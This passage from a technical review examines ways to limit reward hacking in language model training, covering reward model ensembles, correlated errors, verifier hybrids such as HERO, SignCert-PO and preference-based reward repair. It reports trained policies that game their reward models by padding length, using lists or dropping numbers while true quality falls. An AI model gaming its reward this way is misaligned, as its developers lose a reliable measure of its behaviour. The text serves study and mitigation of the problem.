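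Relative thresholds have a similar weakness. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that a budget set as a fraction of the unconstrained cost has no fixed meaning, because it depends on how bad the unconstrained policy was. For real use, they suggest basing budgets on knowledge of teaching, such as by requiring measurable progress in a certain share of lessons.

A well-chosen threshold still cannot correct a mistake in the original reward. For example, the warehouse robot that arrives at the dock without its parcel would satisfy even EIPO's constraint.

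## Ensembles of reward models

Training on a reward model commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones, because its size doesn't depend on whether the reward model scores a given response correctly. An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models into one reward, is meant to be more selective. This helps if the models make different mistakes, because a response that one model overrates will then seldom get too high a score from the rest.

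### Building an ensemble and combining its scores

The usual method is to train the same reward model several times. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies on identical data with identical settings and varied only the random seed. The seed determines the starting values of the network's last layer, which turns internal features into a score, and the order of the training examples. They tried three ways of combining the scores:

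- the mean
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

Suppose five models score three answers to the same question, and λ is 0.5. Answer A is sound. Answer B is poor but exploits a flaw in one model, and answer C is poor but exploits a flaw that all five share.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
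|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| B | 9, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2.4 | 0 | −3.1 |
| C | 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4.0 | 3 | 3.8 |

The mean ranks B above A because B's one inflated score outweighs its four low ones. The minimum and the variance penalty rank A above B, but all three rules rank C first.

The cautious rules need the models' scores to be on a common scale, and training on preferences doesn't guarantee this. A preference-trained model learns only from score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt doesn't change its fit. If one member scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the minimum is always that member's score, and the ensemble acts as a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum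 of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The mean doesn't need this correction when it only ranks answers to one prompt, because the constants shift every answer's mean equally.

All these rules require running every model on every response. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the models' weights instead of their scores, so only one network has to be run. The two kinds of averaging would give identical scores if a reward model were just a weighted sum of fixed features. In deep networks, the scores agree only approximately, and only if the models are similar enough. Networks pretrained separately usually store the same features in different places, so averaging their weights would mix unrelated features. Eisenstein and colleagues note that weight averaging had been tried only on models that share a pretrained starting point, which is a serious restriction.

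### Results against a gold model

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward, a policy with 1.4 billion and, in most tests, proxy reward models with 44 million. They also ran a version in which they flipped 25% of the gold model's preference labels, because human annotators often disagree.

In best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500, all three ensembles reached a higher final gold score than the average single model. The gain was up to about 30% with clean labels and 70 to 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum or penalising variance never led to overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

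Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty, which penalises moving away from the reference policy, with a weight of 0.01. The ensemble's practical benefit here was that it needed a much weaker penalty than a single reward model, which required a weight of 0.2. A penalty that large clearly lowered the final gold score.

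The spread of the five scores during PPO suggests why caution helped. With noisy labels, their variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was probably drifting towards responses like answer B.

Adding a fourth member to the ensemble made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth made little. The gains from using an ensemble added to those from a larger reward model or more preference data.

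The test favoured ensembles in one respect, because randomly flipped labels contain no consistent bias for all the models to learn. Real annotators may share a bias, such as a preference for confident or lengthy answers, and every model trained on their labels will then tend to learn it.

### Varying the pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and asked at which stage of training ensemble members need to differ. A reward model is normally a pretrained language model fine-tuned to score responses. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a finetune ensemble combines five that share one pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning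 seed.

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries that are consistent with their source. The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data resembling the training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. The models' rankings also diverged further as a policy was trained against one of them, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

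Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with a still larger T5 reward model, counting how often a chosen response beat one from the original policy. On the Reddit task with best-of-n sampling, responses chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons on average, those chosen by a finetune ensemble 87.3%, and those chosen by a pretrain ensemble 90%. Compared with the single model, varying the fine-tuning seed removed about a seventh of the losses and varying the pretraining seed about a third.

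The rule for combining scores mattered less than what made the ensemble members differ. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, except with smaller models on the Reddit task, where the cautious rules did slightly better. Coste and colleagues' mean ensemble overoptimised, but only with noisy labels and heavy optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled at most 64 responses per prompt in their best-of-n tests, so the two results need not conflict.

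Reinforcement learning changed the policy much more, and the judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only when the reward models were the smallest size. PaLM-2, a language model not trained on the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge. A judge trained on the same preferences as the ensemble may therefore miss some of the ensemble's errors.

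### Flaws that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then measured specific bad behaviors in policies trained on individual reward models and in a policy trained on the mean reward of the pretrain ensemble.

In the conversation task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were in list format. After training, about 50% of responses were lists for the policies trained on three of the five single reward models, and also for the policy trained on the ensemble. In the Reddit task, training on the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and their overlap with the post, measured as the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the consistency task, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, whichever reward model the policy trained on.

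The models could learn to reward length because preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. On the consistency task, they could learn to reward summaries that make few specific claims, since these are unlikely to contradict their source. All five models learned this easy pattern, and ensembles gave only small improvements on the task. The lists are more worrying because counting lists in the preference data would not have revealed the problem in advance.

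Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a general reason. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases, where small differences between models change the result. But far from their training data, the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and training the policy pushes it towards those regions.

### How many models an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much error averaging can remove. Let J be the number of models, σ² the variance of each model's error, and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two models. Adding up the errors of all J models gives J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

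σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

If ρ is 0, this is σ²/J, the familiar benefit of averaging. If ρ is 1, it is σ², and the extra models contribute nothing. Another way to express the result is the effective number of models, the number of fully independent models whose average would have the same error variance:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five models with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent models. A hundred count as 1.98, and adding more can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. This fits the finding that a fifth member added little, although Coste and colleagues didn't measure the correlation.

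The formula comes from survey statistics. In 2026, Kohli applied it to nine leading language models from seven families, used as judges, and found that they were equivalent to about two independent votes. If all pairs were equally correlated, that would mean a correlation of about 0.44. So using judges from different developers doesn't by itself make their errors independent.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also supports averaging with a theoretical argument. It bounds the difference between policies trained on two rewards by the distance between those rewards, measured on the original policy's responses. It applies this bound to the average of several reward models drawn from one distribution, such as models from repeated training runs. As the number of models grows, their average approaches the mean of that distribution, which still contains any bias that all the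 runs share.

### What searching does to the remaining error

A small average error can still do harm if the optimiser looks for the responses where the error is large. Afrin and Shihab analysed a search that draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Suppose the errors have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v, where v is the variance of the mean error. The ensemble then overrates the chosen response, on average, by at most

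√(2v log K)

plus any constant error that applies to every answer to the prompt. The logarithm is the natural one. The table takes σ² as 1 and K as 100.

| Models | Error correlation | Effective number | v | Bound on overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 2.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.15 |

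With a correlation of 0.5 and 100 candidates, going from one model to five lowers the bound only from 3.03 to 2.35. A designer could get the same reduction with a single model by drawing 16 candidates instead of 100. If the designer draws more candidates because the ensemble seems to make it safe, the bound for five models returns to 3.03 at about 2,150 candidates.

The formula gives only an upper bound on the overrating. The corresponding bound on lost quality, compared with the best candidate available, is twice as large: 2√(2v log K). In simulations with bell-shaped errors, the actual overrating never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the actual loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The formula also depends on the errors staying calibrated throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors stay calibrated, but they warn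 that policy training can break this calibration by moving the policy into regions where the reward models are unreliable.

### Disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Many safeguards, including the variance penalty, treat disagreement between reward models as a warning sign. If the error of each of J models is the sum of a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own, and all these parts are independent of one another, then the mean error has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while the average disagreement is Var(u)(J − 1)/J. The disagreement doesn't depend on c, so it can't reveal errors that all the models share.

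Choosing the ensemble with the least disagreement can mean choosing the one with the less accurate average, because errors that all the models share don't make them disagree. If five models have independent errors of variance 1, their average disagreement is 0.8 and the variance of their mean error is only 0.2. If they share nine-tenths of the variance, disagreement falls to 0.08 and the variance of the mean error rises to 0.92.

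Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores can separate true quality from an error that all the models share. Suppose every model gives answer A a score of 8 and answer B a score of 6. These could be the true qualities, or A could really be worth 6 and B worth 8, with every model overrating A by 2 and underrating B by 2. Both cases produce the same scores, so anything computed from the scores alone is also the same, including the models' disagreement, which is zero. The general proof extends this to any pattern of shared error, because adding the pattern to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged.

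The designer therefore needs either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble (an anchor) or a justified assumption about how the models' errors arise. Human ratings or a verifier could serve as an anchor. Researchers often use one stronger reward model, which has errors too. If that model underrates an answer by 1, every member of the ensemble appears to overrate the answer by 1, as if they shared a flaw. An anchor with independent noise of variance τ² adds τ² to the apparent variance of the mean error but doesn't change the disagreement among the members.

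An auditor can remove the anchor noise by using two anchors whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The auditor computes the ensemble's errors against each anchor separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one anchor with noise of variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623. The method requires independent errors, which two closely related language models would probably not provide.

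Disagreement might still help a designer choose which examples people should label next, but there is little evidence for this. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing examples by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random. In Afrin and Shihab's own pilot, with three training runs per method, the average gain in a held-out judge's score was 0.023, with a confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

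### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab audited five public reward models: three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models each wrote 32 responses per prompt, and a Llama-based reward model outside the ensemble measured response quality.

| Language model writing the responses | Models in ensemble | Effective number | Overrating of chosen response | Quality lost |
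|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million parameters | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million parameters | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four models from three families were equivalent to about one and a half independent models. They reduced the overrating by 33% and 46%, but the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can thus make the reported score more accurate without choosing much better responses. Each ensemble size was tested with only one set of models, so part of the change may be due to which models were added rather than how many. The estimates also count the Llama-based judge's own errors as errors the models share, which would make the effective number of models look too low.

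A stricter audit avoided both problems. It used grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K, whose final answers a program can check, and tested all 31 possible combinations of the five reward models on the same responses. On average, the five-model ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points).

No method of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain mean. With 32 candidates and all five models, picking the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct one for 10.0% of the 120 test problems. The minimum and the variance-based rules gave 10.8%, and the single model that had looked best beforehand gave 7.5%. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%, so every rule lost most of the available benefit. However, only 3% of the answers the language model wrote were correct, so the audit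 could have missed real differences between the rules.

A trustworthy anchor was hard to find for open-ended writing. Two outside reward models from different families ranked maths answers somewhat alike, with a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so answers that scored higher on one model tended to score slightly lower on the other. The estimated loss of quality depended heavily on which model served as the anchor.

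Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for the maths task. In all 855 cases they computed with 80 pairs of answers, the guaranteed limits were no tighter than the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

### More varied and cheaper ensembles

One response to shared errors is to combine models from different developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this while training a language model on GSM8K. The reward was the average log-probability that four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, gave to "Yes" when asked whether a solution was right. It did not use the known answers. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model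 being trained, which made the ensemble less independent, but the other three were frozen and their combined scores did not prevent the decline.

Larger ensembles also take more compute. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied self-rewarding training, in which a model's own outputs supply the reward, and used several copies of the model trained on separate parts of the data. The copies quickly became more varied, and larger ensembles were more varied than smaller ones. The paper recommends using two copies. With a fixed budget of 16 sampled answers per problem, accuracy improved only marginally from two copies to four, and levelled off or slipped slightly at eight, when each copy could contribute just two answers.

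In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) put the variety inside one network. They copy parts of each layer eight times and call each copy an expert. One expert processes every input, and a learned router chooses among the other seven. After training on preferences, they merge the experts into an ordinary network by averaging their parameters, with a fixed weight of 0.75 on the expert that is always active. The merged model scored a batch of responses in 382 milliseconds, the same as a standard reward model, while an ensemble of four took 1,544. Training took about two hours, compared with one for a single model and four for the ensemble.

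They then trained policies on the merged model and on four-model ensembles, and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the responses. The best version of the merged model won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean ensemble and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. A version trained with four experts per input instead of six won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The method generally reached higher gold scores than WARM with three models, though its gold score still declined after peaking.

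These results support the claim about efficiency better than the claim about quality. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and in the T5 experiments this kind of overlap made a judge too lenient. The standard reward model was also a weak baseline, since it identified the preferred response in only 44.6% of pairs on one helpfulness benchmark, where guessing would get 50%. And merging doesn't address errors that all the experts learn from the same data.

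### Making one reward model more robust

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) use a single reward model instead of an ensemble and estimate how fragile its outputs are. In the training method they use, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the most damaging mistake is giving an advantage the wrong sign.

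Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to flip that sign. This distance is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where A is the advantage, h is the list of features that the last layer receives for the response, and h̄ is the group's average list. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε (epsilon) sets the degree of caution. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two responses both have features at a distance of 2 from the average. A response with an advantage of 0.5 has Δ = 0.25 and keeps 60% of its influence. One with an advantage of 0.1 has Δ = 0.05 and gets a weight of −1, so training pushes it in the opposite direction.

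Ono and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on one reward model and with a three-model ensemble that used the variance penalty. The table gives the percentage of responses that a gold model preferred to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble of three | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
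| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summary tests, and on the smallest policy it did worse than no training. It did better than the single model on both instruction tests, where ordinary training had made the policy worse. These results are far less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, but Ono and colleagues used three smaller models to keep the total size similar to that of the single model, whereas Coste and colleagues added full-size models. The smaller size doesn't fully explain the poor results, because the ensemble still did badly on the smallest policy when its members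 were larger. Four of the six ensemble figures come from a single run.

SignCert-PO added almost no computing time and had the highest score in five of the six tests, including against two methods that the table leaves out. In the sixth, summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a method that regularises the reward model beat it with 78.3%. The settings for all methods were chosen using the gold model, which a designer without one couldn't do. SignCert-PO also needed a KL penalty, and when the penalty weight was very low, its gold score collapsed as in ordinary training.

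The method identifies judgments that a small change in the reward model would reverse. A reward model that consistently scores long answers far too high gives them a large advantage, which can make Δ large and leave the error's influence almost unreduced. As with an ensemble, detecting this kind of error requires information from outside the reward model.

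## Combining rules, verifiers and learned rewards

A hand-written rule or a verifier can supply the outside information that an ensemble lacks, because it makes different mistakes from a reward model. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to check automatically, for example because the answer is a set of numbers that can come in any order.

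| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based verifier | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best rule-based verifier | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The best rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected almost a third of the correct ones. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted nearly all the correct answers and almost half of the wrong ones. But the reward model gives every answer its own score, while a verifier doesn't show which failed answer came closest. Methods that combine the two are designed to keep the verifier's reliability without losing these finer distinctions.

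### Adding, gating and ranking within groups

Let v be the verifier's result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let m be the reward model's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. There are three simple ways to combine them:

- Adding: the reward is wv + (1 − w)m, where w is the weight on the verifier.
- Gating: the reward is v(1 + λm), so the reward model's score counts only if the answer passes.
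- Ranking within groups: the verifier divides the answers into passes and fails, and the reward model orders the answers inside each group.

The table scores five answers to one problem in all three ways, with w = 0.3 and λ = 0.5. In the last column, answers that pass score between 0.95 and 1.05, and answers that fail score between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Answer | v | m | Adding | Gating | Within groups |
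|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| Correct but clumsy | 1 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Correct, in a format the verifier rejects | 0 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Wrong but polished | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.05 |

Adding puts the polished wrong answer above the clumsy correct one. A weight above 0.375 would fix this case, and a weight above 0.5 would put every pass above every fail. But that holds only while m stays between 0 and 1, and raw reward-model scores have no fixed range. In one training run by Tao and colleagues, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, so a weight that was safe at the start might not have stayed safe. (The constrained methods described earlier adjust such a weight during training.)

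Gating gives no reward to a polished wrong answer, but it also gives none to a correct answer in an unusual format. If all the answers to a problem fail, they get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Ranking within groups avoids this because failed answers still differ in score.

### What a gate did to search behaviour

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used a gate to train a judge, a language model that compares two long answers and can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical papers before deciding. The reward for the judge is

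R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) × λ × R_tool

R_EM is 1 if the judge picks the better answer and 0 otherwise. R_tool is 1 if it chooses the right search tool and 0 if it chooses a wrong one. With λ at 0.5, a correct judgement earns 1.5 with the right tool and 1 with a wrong one. A wrong judgement earns 0 whichever tool the judge chose. Both parts of this reward come from rules, but the gate would work the same way on a learned score.

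They also trained the judge with altered versions of the reward. Without the tool reward, the judge avoided searching, wrote shorter outputs and became noticeably less accurate. With the tool reward but no gate, it searched far too much in both training and testing, because it was rewarded for choosing the right tool even when its judgement was wrong. Doubling λ with the gate in place made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

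This is good evidence that the gate matters, but the ungated version may have differed in other ways too, because its stated reward range of −0.5 to 1.5 doesn't fit a tool reward of 0 or 1. The gate still leaves some incentive for needless searches, because it rewards searching whenever the judgement is correct, whether or not the search helped.

The finished 7-billion-parameter judge was right in 91.3% of comparisons on test sets built the same way as its training data. Another judge trained on the same data without tools reached 68.0%. The difference shows the value of searching but doesn't measure the effect of the gate.

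### HERO: ranking inside the verifier's groups

Tao and colleagues call their version of ranking within groups HERO, short for Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization. For each problem, the policy writes several answers and the verifier divides them into passes and fails. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores inside each group:

- failed answers: −α + 2α × (m − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
- passed answers: 1 − β + 2β × (m − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

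The lowest and highest scores come from the same group as the answer. With α and β both at 0.05, this gives the last column of the table above. Any answer that passes still gets a higher reward than every answer that fails, however large the raw scores become.

HERO also gives each problem a weight, which depends on how widely the reward model's scores for its answers vary. If σ is the standard deviation of those scores and σ̄ its running average over problems, the weight is

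w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

With a minimum of 0.5, a maximum of 2 and k = 5, a problem with average variation gets a weight of 1.25. A problem whose σ is 0.5 above average gets 1.89, and one whose σ is 0.5 below gets 0.61. The paper's appendix lists 0.4, 3 and 6 for these constants instead. The weighting is meant to concentrate training on problems whose answers differ in quality. But wide variation could also mean that the reward model is unreliable on a problem, and the formula would then give extra weight to the reward model's errors.

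The main experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, after brief fine-tuning on 2,000 of its own correct solutions. Each run then trained on 2,000 maths problems that were all "easy-to-verify", all "hard-to-verify", or half of each. A problem was easy to verify if a generated solution had passed the verifier, and hard to verify if it had failed. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o compared with the known solutions.

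| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
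| Half of each | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Half of each | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Half of each | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every comparison, including those that used a second, weaker language model, where it led by 2 to 6 points. Training with the verifier alone on the hard-to-verify problems left the policy slightly worse on the easy-to-check tests than before reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues explain that the policy's answers to one of these problems often all fail the verifier, which leaves nothing to learn from. But a solution can fail a verifier because it is wrong, so the hard-to-verify set probably contains many problems that are hard to solve rather than hard to verify.

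The reward-model results are less trustworthy. On all four easy-to-check benchmarks, they are identical to the decimal for the hard-to-verify and mixed training sets, which is unlikely for separate runs. The training curves for the hard-to-verify set also show accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark collapsing from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and nearly zero by step 150, while the reward model's score kept rising. The table's average includes a MATH500 accuracy of 79.6%, which must come from before the collapse or from another run.

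Adding the two scores did not work nearly as well as HERO. The table below gives results for training on easy-to-verify problems. Its last column covers only HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-verify benchmarks.

| Reward | Easy-to-check tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, weight 0.1 on the verifier | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, weight 0.5 on the verifier | 58.7 | 61.4 |
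| Sum, weight 0.9 on the verifier | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without weighting of problems | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

None of the three sums clearly beat the verifier alone. HERO kept most of its advantage on HardVerify-Math without weighting the problems, so the advantage came mainly from ranking answers within groups. In a further test, ranking only the failed answers scored 68.4, ranking only the passed ones scored 65.2, and ranking neither scored 62.2. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger changed little. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, with one answer to each, so every score has a standard error of about 3 points. The overall gain of 12 points is much larger than that error, but most of the differences between versions of HERO are not.

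### How far the bounds protect HERO

HERO's bounds ensure that passing answers get higher rewards than failing ones, but they don't always limit the reward model's influence. Tao and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. In its usual form, GRPO then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. If all the answers to a problem fail, this division cancels α, so a range of 0.05 has the same effect as a range of 0.5.

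Suppose the policy had written only the last three answers in the five-answer table. Their rewards of 0.04, 0.05 and −0.05 would become advantages of about 0.6, 0.8 and −1.4. Training would raise the probability of the polished wrong answer more than that of the correct answer in an unusual format. On such a problem, HERO is equivalent to training on the reward model alone, which led to the collapse on hard-to-verify problems. Dividing by the standard deviation would also cancel HERO's weight for each problem, so the weight must be applied after the division to have any effect.

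The verifier's mistakes also distort HERO's rewards. The average reward across all five answers in the group is 0.41, so the correct answer in an unusual format is well below average and training makes it less likely. HERO can reward a wrongly rejected answer only when no other answer passes. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, HERO gives it at least 0.95, whatever the reward model's score. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that HERO depends on a reasonably accurate verifier and limit their claims to maths.

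### Learning a correction to a hand-written reward

A designer may have a hand-written reward that is mostly right but pays too much for a few kinds of behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a reward and learn a correction to it from preferences. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), trains the policy on

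r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where r_proxy is the hand-written reward and g is a neural network that starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, which may be mediocre.
3. Ask which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Fit g to all the preferences collected so far.

The corridor shows why this can take several rounds. With a bonus of 0.2 for entering state 2, looping between states 1 and 2 earns 0.947 and walking to the goal earns 0.836. Suppose the reference policy walks to the goal, a person prefers that to the loop, and g becomes −0.05 for the move from state 2 back to state 1. The loop then earns only 0.734, but the agent can step from state 2 to state 3 and back, which still earns 0.947. In the next round, the person again prefers walking to the goal, and g becomes −0.05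 for the move from state 3 back to state 2. That loop then earns 0.756, and walking to the goal is the best policy. The repair changed g for two of the nine possible moves.

The preferences alone don't determine this correction, because g could also have raised the reward for walking. PBRR's loss function therefore has three terms:

- a standard preference loss, which is low when the corrected reward agrees with the preferences
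- λ₁ times the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the hand-written reward ranked correctly
- λ₂ times the average of g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory in pairs it ranked wrongly

g(τ) is the total discounted correction along trajectory τ. The second term discourages changes where the hand-written reward was already right. The third favours lowering the reward for the bad trajectory over raising it for the good one. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over the rounds, so that enough preferences can override these assumptions.

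Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations used by Pan and colleagues, and on a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. After two reward updates, PBRR did much better than every alternative in three of the four environments, and in the traffic simulation it matched a method that learned a whole reward from preferences. Over the full preference budget, it matched or beat every alternative in all four. Some methods that learned from scratch could catch up with enough preferences, but their results fluctuated between rounds, so a designer who couldn't measure the true reward would not know when to stop.

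Both the loss and the choice of trajectories contributed. With the standard preference loss alone, PBRR was less stable and earned less reward in every environment. Other repair methods given the new loss matched PBRR only in the traffic simulation. PBRR still did at least as well as the alternatives when the reference policy was random. It also worked in the glucose simulation, where the hand-written reward undervalues good treatment because of its cost, so lowering rewards was not the obvious repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the patient's health as the true reward in that simulation, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice. However, longer training on the repaired glucose reward eventually made results worse.

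A program generated all of these preferences from the true reward, with some random noise, so none came from people. Each comparison covered two whole trajectories. A glucose trajectory lasts 20 days (5,760 five-minute steps), and a doctor might struggle to say which of two such records is better. Each method also had only three runs per environment.

PBRR has two sets of theoretical results. The first bounds total regret during learning, but for a version with an extra exploration step that the experiments left out. The second applies to the version tested and guarantees that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This result assumes noiseless preferences over every pair of trajectories and a correction that agrees with all of them. The guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor, although PBRR's policies beat the reference policy in every environment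 in the experiments.

### Removing known biases from a reward model

PBRR repairs a hand-written reward with learned preferences. A designer can also do the reverse and edit a learned reward model by hand to correct a known bias. The last layer of a reward model usually computes a weighted sum w · h, where h is a list of internal features of the response and w is a list of weights. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) look for a direction in h that represents the bias and remove it.

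The direction for length, p, is computed from short and long versions of the same correct solutions. It is the difference between the two sets' average features, scaled to norm 1. The last layer then computes the score from h − (p · h)p instead of h.

Suppose there are only two features, p points along the first, and w is (0.5, 1). A short correct answer has features (1, 3) and a long wrong one has (5, 2). Their original scores are 3.5 and 4.5, so the wrong answer ranks higher. Removing the first feature changes the scores to 3 and 2, which puts the correct answer first. In a real model, p usually overlaps with features that indicate quality, so removing it can also remove useful information.

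Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark for reward models.

| Bias | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favoured long answers; several newer ones favoured short answers, even wrong ones | Smaller |
| Dislike of hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt | Smaller in all five models |
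| Position in a list of options | Differences of 2 to 28% between positions | Smaller in three models |
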